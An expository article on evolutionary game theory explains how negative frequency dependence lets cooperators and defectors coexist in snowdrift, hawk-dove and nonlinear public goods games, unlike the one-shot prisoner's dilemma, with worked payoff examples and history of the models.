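# Stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors in one-shot games: how negative frequency dependence sustains them

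## What is negative frequency dependence, and why does the prisoner's dilemma lack it?

Evolutionary game theory studies how types of behaviour spread through a population according to their payoffs. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others, and a defector takes such benefits without giving anything up. Many populations contain both. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) starts from the observation that cooperation and its exploitation are both found throughout biology. Yet the best-known model of cooperation, the prisoner's dilemma played once between strangers, predicts a population of only defectors.

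One possible explanation is that many of these populations are playing a different game, in which cooperators get a higher payoff than defectors when cooperators are rare and a lower one when they are common. Such a population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, and returns to it after a small disturbance.

Biologists say a type shows negative frequency dependence when its payoff relative to the other type falls as it becomes more common. The idea is older than its use in game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts that Ronald Fisher used it in 1930 to explain why so many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. When females outnumber males, the average male leaves more descendants than the average female, so parents who produce sons gain. The advantage reverses when males outnumber females, so the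 ratio drifts back towards one to one. Cooperators would need a similar advantage when scarce, and the prisoner's dilemma does not give them one.

### Payoffs and partners

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. That gives four possible payoffs to a player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R | S |
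| **Player defects** | T | P |

A prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, named here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), and the punishment for mutual defection (P). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) illustrates it with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each.

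What happens to a population depends on both the payoffs and who meets whom. The standard assumption is a well-mixed population, in which individuals are paired at random. If 30% of the population cooperates, then cooperators and defectors alike have a 30% chance of meeting a cooperator. The game is also one-shot and anonymous, so partners do not expect to meet again and know nothing about each other's past.

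The number of partners each individual has makes no difference here. Hauert and Miękisz (2018) explain in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* that having few partners makes individual payoffs more variable but doesn't change each type's average payoff, and in a very large population only the averages matter.

### The payoff gap

Let x be the share of cooperators. Then the average payoffs are

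cooperators: xR + (1 − x)S

defectors: xT + (1 − x)P

The usual model of what follows is the replicator dynamics, an equation by which a type's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Nothing in it requires genes. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, mention learning, copying, inheritance and even infection as ways for a successful strategy to spread. With only two types, the population average is itself a blend of the two payoffs, and a line of algebra turns the equation into

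dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff)

The difference on the right is the payoff gap. Since x(1 − x) is positive whenever both types are present, the sign of the gap alone decides which type spreads, and everything else affects only the speed. If half the population cooperates and the gap is +0.2, the share of cooperators rises at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points per unit of time. With the same gap and only 10% cooperators, it rises at 1.8 points. If the gap is −0.2, the share falls at those rates. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) call the same quantity the "gain function" and use it for groups of any size in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*.

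A second tool asks only whether a population can resist newcomers, and says nothing about the path it takes. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the concept into wide use in 1973. For games between two players the definition has two parts:

- No alternative does better against the established strategy than the established strategy does against itself.
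- If some alternative does equally well against the established strategy, then the established strategy does better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself.

The second part deals with ties. Suppose that two players who both choose A get 2 each, while players in every other pairing get 1 each. In a population of B-players, a single A-player does as well as everyone else, so selection doesn't remove it. Once a second A-player appears, the two occasionally meet, earn 2 each, and begin to spread, so B is not an ESS even though it is a best reply to itself.

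In the prisoner's dilemma, no mixture gives cooperators and defectors equal payoffs. A lone cooperator among defectors earns S, which is less than P, so defection is an ESS. Cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators earns T, which is more than R. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded more generally that when encounters are random and unrepeated, any mixture of inherited strategies evolves to a state in which everyone defects.

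### The donation game

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, everyone receives bx on average. Cooperators also lose c, so their average payoff is bx − c, against bx for defectors, and the payoff gap is −c.

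With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7 when 90% of the population cooperates. When 10% cooperates, cooperators earn −0.7 and defectors 0.3. Everyone is much better off in the first population, but cooperators earn 1 less than defectors in both. Increasing b would not narrow this gap, because defectors receive the benefit just as often as cooperators do.

Because the gap is constant, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at rate c under the replicator dynamics. If c = 1 and cooperators start at 99% of the population, they fall to half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. *Well-mixed populations* (Hauert, 2004) includes a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma with the same starting share, and the cooperators go extinct. As they disappear, the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls from nearly 2 to 0.

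Selection in the donation game is thus frequency-independent. Hauert and Miękisz trace this to equal gains from switching, which means that a player gains the same amount, c, by changing from cooperation to defection whether the partner cooperates (T − R) or defects (P − S). This property requires benefits to be additive. Similarly, according to *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*, selection involving goods that a whole group shares is frequency-independent only if the benefit is linear or selection is weak enough for a straight line to be a good approximation.

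It also depends on both types meeting cooperators equally often. If a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability p and a defector's partner with probability q, the gap becomes b(p − q) − c. Random matching makes p and q equal, which is why b dropped out. Cooperators can do better than defectors if something raises p far enough above q, and Doebeli and Hauert regard this positive assortment as the essential feature of every mechanism that promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

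Repeated play can sustain cooperation through reciprocity, since players who copy their partner's last move end up cooperating mostly with those who cooperate back. Reputation can sustain it when people help those known to have helped others. In a spatially structured population, cooperators can form clusters and receive most of their benefits from one another. Without repetition, recognition or spatial structure, the payoffs of the single encounter have to explain any cooperation that survives.

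The replicator dynamics with random matching also assume that individuals competing to reproduce or to be imitated do not play against each other. Hauert and Miękisz showed that if each individual has k partners and one of them is always its current competitor, cooperators' payoff minus defectors' in the donation game becomes −c − b/k. Cooperators then disappear faster, because a cooperator gives part of the benefit it provides to the defector it is competing with.

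### Relative payoff, not own payoff

Definitions of negative frequency dependence often leave out the word "relative" before "fitness", which causes confusion. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, describe it as a per capita loss of fitness as a type's relative abundance rises. Read literally, that is a claim about the type's own payoff. In the donation game, a defector's own payoff, bx, falls as defectors replace cooperators, so defectors would qualify as negatively frequency-dependent. They take over anyway, because cooperators' payoff falls just as fast.

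A type's advantage can also shrink as it spreads even though its own payoff rises. Suppose cooperators earn 1 + x on average and defectors earn 3x, where x is the fraction of cooperators. As cooperators spread, their payoff rises from about 1 to about 2, but defectors' payoff rises faster. The cooperators' advantage is 1 − 2x, which is positive when x is below one half and negative when it is above, so the population settles at half cooperators.

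A type can have an advantage when rare even if its own payoff never changes. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) gives a model with two genotypes, A and B, in which only A's fitness depends on the mix. As an illustration, suppose A's fitness is 10 − 5p, where p is A's share of the population, and B's is always 8. A is fitter than B when p is below 0.4 and less fit when p is above it, so the two coexist with A at 40%. B has the advantage when rare because A is then common and its fitness is below 8.

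Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding any constant to what both types earn against a given kind of partner does not change the replicator dynamics. This is why a type's own payoff is such a poor guide to how the population will change. For example, if everybody received a bonus of 10 for each cooperator they met, both types' payoffs would rise steeply with the share of cooperators, but the population would follow exactly the same course as before.

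Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, avoids the problem by defining the concept through relative fitness. The definition also requires the fitness advantage to depend on a type's share of the population, not on its absolute numbers. When a population of only one type grows towards the limit of its resources, its growth slows but its share stays at 100%, so the slowdown is density dependence. Brisson argues that influenza strains are often mistaken for a case of negative frequency dependence in the same way. A new strain spreads because few hosts are immune to it, and it would spread just as well if no other strain were circulating. The distinction also applies to cooperation. *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* separates models in which the growth of cheats depends on the proportion of cooperators from models in which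 it depends on their number.

### What a stable mixture requires

Negative frequency dependence alone is not enough to sustain cooperators. With Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 1 + 4x, where x is the fraction of cooperators, so the gap is −1 − x. This gap falls from −1 to −2 as cooperators become more common, so the game has negative frequency dependence by the definition above. It still ends in universal defection because the gap is always negative. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that the prisoner's dilemma always lacks negative frequency dependence. The donation game lacks it, while other versions can have it, but not in a form that helps cooperators.

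A stable mixture must meet two requirements. First, each type must be able to increase when it is rare, which is called mutual invasibility. A few cooperators among defectors earn about S while the defectors earn about P, so cooperators can invade if S > P. A few defectors among cooperators earn about T while the cooperators earn about R, so defectors can invade if T > R. Second, the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors' payoff must cross zero from positive to negative as the share of cooperators increases. Cooperators then earn more than defectors below the crossing, so their share rises towards it, and earn less above it, so their share falls back. A crossing in the opposite direction is a tipping point, from which the population moves to all cooperators or all defectors depending on which side it starts.

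In two-player games, the gap is a linear function of x, running from S − P at x = 0 to R − T at x = 1, so mutual invasibility and a downward crossing imply each other. In larger groups, the gap can be nonlinear. Mutual invasibility still guarantees at least one stable mixture, but the results of Peña and colleagues also allow a mixture that is stable once established even though a few cooperators could not have invaded a population of defectors. Only the downward crossing is therefore necessary for a stable mixture in every game.

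Christie and McNickle state that two types cannot coexist if one is fitter at every mix, however strong the frequency dependence. To test for coexistence, they recommend introducing a small number of each type into a population of the other and checking whether the rare type increases in both cases. Evidence that cheating bacteria lose relative fitness as they become common does not establish coexistence, because one type could still be fitter at every mix.

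In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors can invade a population of cooperators because T > R, but cooperators cannot invade a population of defectors because a cooperator who meets a defector earns less than a second defector would (S < P). Cooperators therefore earn less than defectors at both extremes, and because the payoff gap changes linearly with the frequency of cooperators, they also earn less in every mixture in between. If S exceeded P while T still exceeded R, each type could invade when rare, as in the snowdrift game.

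## Which two-player games produce a stable mixture?

When S > P and T > R, the sizes of these two differences determine the mixture at which the population settles.

### Where the payoffs are equal

At an equilibrium with both types present, cooperators and defectors earn the same on average:

xR + (1 − x)S = xT + (1 − x)P

Putting the payoffs against cooperators on one side and the payoffs against defectors on the other gives

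x(T − R) = (1 − x)(S − P)

and solving for x gives the equilibrium share of cooperators:

x* = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R)

S − P is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the partner defects. T − R is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the partner cooperates. At equilibrium, the ratio of cooperators to defectors equals the ratio of S − P to T − R. If S − P is 2 and T − R is 1, there are two cooperators for every defector.

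The mathematician John Haigh derived an equivalent formula in an appendix to Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974). He also proved that every game with two strategies has at least one ESS, unless a player's own choice has no effect on its payoff. Games with three strategies may have none.

The formula also gives a value of x* between 0 and 1 when S − P and T − R are both negative, but the mixture is then unstable. For example, if R = 1, P = 0, T = 0.5 and S = −1, x* is two thirds. If 70% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.4 and defectors 0.35, so cooperation spreads further. If 60% cooperates, cooperators earn 0.2 and defectors 0.3, so cooperation declines. In both cases the population moves away from x*, which is a tipping point.

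### Four classes of game

Leaving ties aside, the signs of S − P and R − T, the payoff gap at the two extremes, sort all symmetric two-player games with two strategies into four classes:

| S − P | R − T | Outcome in a well-mixed population | Typical game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Cooperators take over | By-product mutualism |
| Negative | Negative | Defectors take over | Prisoner's dilemma |
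| Positive | Negative | The population settles at x* | Snowdrift, chicken or hawk-dove |
| Negative | Positive | Cooperators take over from above x*, defectors from below it | Stag hunt |

In one class of games, cooperators always win. Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, gives the biological example of by-product mutualism, where helping others is a side effect of doing what is best for oneself. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, call this class "no conflict". The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the others do so too, and a waste of effort if they don't.

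Only the combination S > P and T > R makes the gap cross zero from positive to negative. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, give the two inequalities as necessary and sufficient for a stable mixture. A tie between S and P is not enough, because if T > R, the gap is then negative whenever any cooperators are present, and defectors take over.

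The two inequalities don't require mutual cooperation to be better than cooperating alone. It is better in the snowdrift game, where T > R > S > P, but not in a game that Sugden (2005) describes in *Coordination*. Two drivers approach a crossroads, and each can slow down or maintain speed. If only one slows down, both get through safely and that driver loses a little time. If both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first, which Sugden takes to be worse for both of them. The outcome is worst if neither slows down. If slowing down counts as cooperation, the ranking is T > S > R > P. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, half the drivers slow down at equilibrium. Cooperators' payoff, 2 − x, falls as they become more common, whereas it rises in the snowdrift game.

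### The snowdrift game

EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, introduces the snowdrift game with a story about two drivers heading home in a blizzard, stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road takes a total labour of c, where b is larger than c. If both shovel, they split the labour. If only one does, both still get home, but the shoveller does all the work. If neither does, both remain stuck.

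| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shovels** | R = b − c/2 | S = b − c |
| **Player stays in the car** | T = b | P = 0 |

In the donation game, cooperating with a defector brings −c. A driver who shovels alone also gets home, and so earns b − c, which is more than the 0 from waiting. Against a driver who shovels, staying in the car is still better, by c/2. Substituting S − P = b − c and T − R = c/2 into the formula gives

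x* = (b − c) / (b − c + c/2) = (2b − 2c) / (2b − c) = 1 − c/(2b − c)

If b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, and x* is 1 − 2/4, or one half. Cooperators then earn 2 half the time, when they meet another cooperator, and 1 when they meet a defector, for an average of 1.5. Defectors earn 3 when they meet a cooperator and 0 when they meet another defector, which also averages 1.5.

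When the share of cooperators is x, cooperators earn 1 + x and defectors earn 3x. Cooperators therefore earn more when x is below one half, and defectors earn more when x is above it. If the strategy that earns more spreads, the share of cooperators moves back toward one half after a disturbance, so the mixture is stable.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
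| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

When the share of cooperators is 0.4, they earn more than defectors, and under the replicator dynamics their share rises at 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points per unit of time. At 0.6, it falls at the same rate. In both cases, the share moves halfway back to equilibrium in about 1.4 units of time.

Both types benefit from meeting more shovellers, but defectors benefit more. A cooperator who meets a shoveller instead of someone who stays in the car saves half the labour, which is worth 1, while a defector gets home, which is worth 3. For any b and c, cooperators' average payoff rises with x at a rate of c/2, and defectors' rises at the larger rate of b.

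The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay used the same picture in an exchange with Sugden about public goods. In *Indivisibility, Probability and Game Theory*, he plots the expected payoffs of "suckers" and "free riders" against the likely behaviour of others. The free riders' line crosses the suckers' line from below, which he calls the crux of the matter.

The mixture contains fewer cooperators when the labour is harder (a larger c). With b still at 3, the equilibrium share of cooperators is 80% if c = 1, 50% if c = 2 and about 29% if c = 2.5, and it reaches zero as c approaches 3. One of EvoLudo's simulations starts with very few defectors and ends with roughly 40% cooperators, the share the formula gives when c is three quarters of b.

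Doebeli and Hauert point out that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if c is greater than b but less than 2b. Clearing the road alone is then no longer worth it, although sharing the work still is. With b = 3 and c = 4, for example, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The same situation with two drivers can therefore lead to coexistence or universal defection, depending on how deep the snow is.

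A stable mixture does not require players to split the labour. Sasaki and Okada consider joint ventures in which each player's benefit depends on the total contribution, while each bears only the cost of its own. Suppose everyone receives 3 if one player contributes and 4 if both do, and contributing costs 2. The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, although neither player's contribution reduces the other's cost. The mixture survives because the first contribution adds 3 to the contributor's benefit, which exceeds the cost, while the second adds only 1, which does not. The venture therefore has diminishing returns, meaning that each further contributor adds less benefit than the one before. Without diminishing returns, two players cannot produce a stable mixture in this kind of joint venture with a fixed cost of contributing.

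### Hawks and doves

Behavioural ecologists usually describe the game as a fight. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its payoff by C. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. A hawk that meets a dove therefore gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves have equal chances of winning, so each gets V/2 on average. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

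If doves are the cooperators, then T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. T > R because the prize has a positive value, V. When the harm from an injury, C, is greater than V, P is negative, so S > P. The formula gives a dove share of 1 − V/C and a hawk share of V/C. If V = 2 and C = 8, a quarter of the population are hawks, and both types earn 0.75.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, derived this result for an individual that attacks with probability V/C and showed that the strategy is an ESS. Hawks, doves and every mixture of the two do equally well against it, so its stability depends on the tie-breaking part of the ESS definition. If p is V/C and q is any other probability of attacking, then against an opponent that attacks with probability q, the payoff to p exceeds the payoff to q by C(p − q)²/2. This is always positive, so no alternative can invade.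 If each animal instead always behaves as a hawk or always as a dove, a population in which a fraction V/C are hawks is also stable.

If the gain from the prize exceeds the loss from injury, everyone fights. The payoffs then satisfy T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation in the hawk-dove game means restraint. A dove produces nothing for others to share, but it gives up the chance to seize the whole prize, which leaves its opponent better off whether that opponent is a hawk or a dove. The snowdrift game differs from hawk-dove only in its story, although according to EvoLudo, hawk-dove and chicken lack the snowdrift game's interpretation in terms of cooperation. Subtracting b − c from every payoff in the snowdrift game does not affect the replicator dynamics, and it leaves T = c, R = c/2, S = 0 and P = c − b. These are the payoffs of a hawk-dove game with V =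 c and C = 2b − c. The two drivers are in effect competing to avoid the labour of clearing the road. The snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2 corresponds to a fight over a prize of 2 with an injury cost of 4, and half the population are hawks.

### From chicken to snowdrift

Chicken is the oldest of the three names. In the version on Stanford University's *Chicken* page, two people drive fast cars towards each other, and the first to swerve is the chicken. A driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 if they crash. If swerving counts as cooperation, these are the payoffs of the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2. Archetti and Scheuring credit the name to Bertrand Russell in 1959 and the first proper definition of the game to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah in 1966.

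Biologists arrived at the same structure through a question about animal fights. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so rarely use their most dangerous weapons on each other. They looked for an explanation based on the advantage to the individual, whereas many earlier writers had answered that serious fighting would harm the species.

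Archetti and Scheuring and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both trace the hawk-dove game to this article, which reports computer simulations of five strategies, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics, "Mouse" never used them and fled from them, and "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless its opponent escalated. The article does not include a strategy called "dove" or the formula V/C.

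The average payoffs of Hawk and Mouse form a game of chicken. A Hawk earned 80 against a Mouse, two Mice earned 29 each, a Mouse earned 19.5 against a Hawk, and two Hawks lost 19.5 each. If these were the only two strategies, the formula would give a stable mixture with about 43% Mice. With all five strategies available, however, Retaliator was an ESS, and Maynard Smith and Price expected the population to consist mainly of Retaliators and a similar strategy that occasionally tested its opponents. They attributed limited fighting to the threat of retaliation.

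Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he invented the hawk-dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people were talking about hawks and doves. In Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, he said that their 1973 article took about three years, partly because Price wanted more mathematics and Maynard Smith had to learn programming to solve the model. The simple game may therefore be older than the article. Maynard Smith and Parker's 1976 article contains the game's familiar form, with "Hawks" and "Doves" and a mixture set by the ratio of prize to injury.

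The name "snowdrift" goes back to the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Around the same time, the political scientist Michael Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, presented chicken as an alternative to the prisoner's dilemma for analysing public goods. Biologists were slower to connect the game with cooperation. In 2005, Doebeli and Hauert observed that it had been well studied as a model of animal conflict but much less as a model of cooperation.

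### Is clearing the road altruistic?

One objection to using the snowdrift game to explain cooperation is that shovelling is just self-interest. A driver whose partner won't help can get home only by shovelling. With b = 3 and c = 2, shovelling raises that driver's payoff from 0 to 1. The partner gets home too, but the driver would have cleared the road anyway. Nobody here accepts a lower payoff to benefit someone else, which is the behaviour that made cooperation puzzling.

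The objection is right about encounters with a defector, but not about encounters with a cooperator. If the partner is already shovelling, a driver who joins in makes a real sacrifice, reducing their own payoff from 3 to 2 while raising the partner's from 1 to 2. Players in an anonymous one-shot game don't know whom they will meet, so the relevant comparison averages over both kinds of encounter. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's average payoff by 2x − 1. Cooperating therefore gives the higher average payoff when fewer than half of the population cooperates, and defecting does when more than half cooperates.

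At the mixture, cooperating doesn't change a player's own average payoff, but it still raises the partner's by 2 on average. Selection thus increases cooperation as long as it benefits the cooperator and reduces it once it leaves the cooperator worse off. The snowdrift game can explain why individuals who provide benefits persist alongside others who don't, but it can't explain a behaviour that consistently leaves those who perform it worse off than those who don't.

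Even so, the drivers disagree about who should do the work. Each would rather shovel than stay stuck, but would prefer that the other did it. Once one driver is shovelling, their combined payoff is 4 whether or not the second joins in, so the second driver's choice only affects how they divide the labour. By-product mutualism has no such conflict, because cooperating is the best choice even when the partner cooperates.

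In one respect, the conflict is sharper in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because refusing to cooperate can lead the other player to cooperate. Sugden (2005), in *Free Riders*, argues that neither player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can realistically hope for a free ride. If one player threatens to withhold cooperation, the other's best response is to defect as well, which leaves both worse off than an agreement to cooperate. In the snowdrift game, the best response to a driver who refuses to shovel is to shovel alone, so both drivers have a reason to hold out. If both do, nobody clears the road, which happens in a quarter of encounters when half the population cooperates.

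Two drivers who could coordinate would avoid that outcome. FAO's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* includes a game of chicken in which a player gets 6 for acting alone and 10 if only the other player acts. If the players toss a coin to decide who acts, each expects 8. If they randomise independently, each expects 7.33, because one time in nine neither acts. Neither has a reason to ignore the result of the toss, so the plan needs no outside enforcement, but it needs a signal that both can see. Anonymous players without such a signal cannot settle in advance who will act.

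Archetti and Scheuring conclude that the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma pose different problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to explain how cooperation can exist at all. In the snowdrift game, cooperators persist without any special mechanism, but there are too few of them. Everyone earns 1.5 at the mixture in the example above, compared with 2 if everyone shovelled.

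## How do stable mixtures arise in groups?

Many cooperative acts benefit a whole group. An alarm call warns every animal within earshot, and an enzyme that one microbe releases breaks down food for its neighbours too. Economists call such a benefit a public good if nobody can exclude others from it and using it leaves no less for everyone else. Groups that produce public goods can reach a stable mixture, as pairs can, but only if the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute.

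Suppose groups of N individuals form at random from a large population in which a fraction x cooperates. Each cooperator pays a cost c, and everyone in the group receives a benefit that rises with the number of contributors. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating pays c and gets back the added benefit, meaning the amount by which one more contribution raises each member's benefit. Since groups form at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chances of finding no, one, two or more contributors among the other N − 1 members. The payoff gap is therefore

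average added benefit − c

where the average runs over the possible numbers of other contributors.

### A linear public good gives no mixture

In the standard public goods game, an experimenter (or nature) multiplies the group's total contributions by a factor r and divides the result equally among all N members. A member who contributes c gets back rc/N from that contribution, however many others contribute, so the payoff gap between contributing and not contributing is rc/N − c, which does not depend on x.

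With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each contributor gets back only 0.6 from their own contribution, a net loss of 0.4. Defectors take over and everyone earns 0, although five contributors would earn 2 each. If r were greater than 5, contributing would give the higher payoff at every x, and cooperators would take over. Except at r = N, where the two strategies tie, the population always ends up all cooperators or all defectors.

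Hauert and McAvoy (2024) point out in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that a linear public goods game is equivalent to each member playing a donation game with each of the others. In the example, each player plays four such games, and in each one a cooperator loses 0.1 and the partner gains 0.6. Larger groups therefore add nothing new to the two-player game as long as contributions add up linearly.

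### Diminishing and increasing returns

In *Co-operation and defection*, the biologist Uzi Motro (1991) worked out what happens when contributions don't simply add up. He uses the example of a flock whose food lies in rich but rare patches. Each bird can help search, which takes effort and carries risks, or let the others search and eat what they find.

Call the added benefit d(0) when nobody else contributes, d(1) when one other member does, and so on up to d(N − 1) when everybody else does. These values fall from first to last under diminishing returns and rise under increasing returns. As Archetti and Scheuring set out Motro's result, the outcome depends on how the cost compares with the two end values:

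| Cost of contributing | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Below both d(0) and d(N − 1) | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |
| Between d(0) and d(N − 1) | A mixture is the only ESS | All-cooperate and all-defect are both ESSs |
| Above both | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |

When cooperators are very rare, a player almost never has another contributor in the group, so the average added benefit is close to d(0). When nearly everyone cooperates, it is close to d(N − 1). A larger x makes it more likely that many others contribute, so under diminishing returns the average falls steadily from d(0) to d(N − 1). If c lies between these two values, the payoff gap crosses zero exactly once, from positive to negative, which gives a stable mixture. Under increasing returns the average rises instead, and the crossing is a tipping point.

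The two-player joint venture in the previous section fits this rule. The first contribution added 3 to each player's benefit, the second added 1, and the cost was 2.

Under diminishing returns, a mixture is therefore possible only if the first contributor gains from contributing. If d(0) is less than c, cooperators lose even when they are the only contributors in their groups, and each further contribution is worth still less.

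### A discounted public good

Motro's result shows when a mixture exists but not the proportion of cooperators in it. In *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) chose a family of benefit curves for which a simple formula gives that proportion. The first contributor produces a benefit b, which all N members share equally. The second produces wb, the third w²b, and so on. Returns diminish if w is less than 1 and increase if w is greater than 1, while w = 1 gives the linear game.

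A player with j contributors among the other members gets back (b/N)wʲ by contributing. Each of the others reduces this return by the factor w if it cooperates and leaves it unchanged if it defects, which on average comes to a factor of 1 − x + wx per member. The payoff gap is therefore

(b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N − 1) − c

and setting it to zero gives

x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N − 1))] / (1 − w)

In groups of three with w = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 0.49, cN/b is 0.49. Its square root is 0.7, so x* = (1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.6. We can check this by averaging the added benefit, which is 1 if neither of the other two members contributes, 0.5 if one does and 0.25 if both do. When 60% of the population cooperates, these cases have probabilities of 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36, so the average added benefit is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.49, which equals the cost.

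The mixture exists when cN/b is between w^(N − 1) and 1 (here, between 0.25 and 1). If w is greater than 1, the same formula gives a tipping point. For example, in groups of three with w = 2 and cN/b = 2.25, cooperation spreads if more than half the population cooperates and disappears if less than half does.

Larger groups usually make cooperation harder in this model, partly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit. With b, c and w as in the example, everyone cooperates in groups of two, but the share of cooperators falls to 60% in groups of three, 26% in groups of four, 10% in groups of five and under 1% in groups of six. In groups of seven, even a lone contributor gets back less than the contribution costs, and cooperation disappears.

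Hauert and colleagues also considered defectors who compete with one another for the benefit, so that each additional defector in a group lowers what the others get. Cooperators can then persist alongside defectors even if b/N is less than c, which is impossible under diminishing returns without such competition.

### Returns that depend on the number of contributors

Hauert and McAvoy start from the standard public goods game but let the multiplier r change with the number of contributors. It is r₁ when one member contributes and moves in equal steps to rₙ when all do. The equilibrium is then

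x* = (N − r₁) / [2(rₙ − r₁)]

Suppose five players can each contribute 1, and the multiplier falls from 8 for a lone contributor to 5 when everyone contributes. A lone contributor gets back 8/5, or 1.6, which is more than the 1 contributed. The fifth contributor raises the total return from 23 to 25 and so gets back only 2/5, or 0.4, which is less than the 1 contributed. The formula gives a stable mixture with half the population cooperating.

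If the multiplier rises from 2 to 5 instead, a lone contributor gets back 0.4 and the fifth gets back 1.6. The formula again gives one half, but that point is now a tipping point. A population with few cooperators therefore ends up with universal defection, whereas in the previous case it ends up with a mixture, even though the two public goods are equally productive when everyone contributes.

A stable mixture requires r₁ > N, so a lone contributor in a group of 100 would have to produce more than 100 times what it puts in. That is plausible for an alarm call, which requires little of the caller and may save many lives, but much less so for a contribution of money or food.

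### Defectors do better in every mixed group

Unless defectors compete with one another for the benefit, every member of a group in these games receives the same benefit and only cooperators pay, so defectors earn c more than the cooperators in their own group. It may seem puzzling that cooperators can ever spread. The discounted public good with groups of three shows how they do. At the equilibrium of 60% cooperators, individuals find themselves in these groups:

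| Contributors in the group | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Share of cooperators in such groups | Share of defectors in such groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 16% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 16% | 48% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.26 | – | 36% | – |

Defectors earn 0.49 more than cooperators in both kinds of mixed group. But 36% of cooperators are in groups where everyone contributes, and 16% of defectors are in groups where nobody does. Both types earn an average of 1.02 across all groups. If only half the population cooperated, cooperators would earn about 0.07 more than defectors on average, while still earning less in every mixed group.

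Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison goes one way within every subgroup but the other way overall. It arises because a cooperator's group always includes at least one contributor, the cooperator itself. Whether this counts as assortment depends on the definition, since the other group members are still drawn at random from the population.

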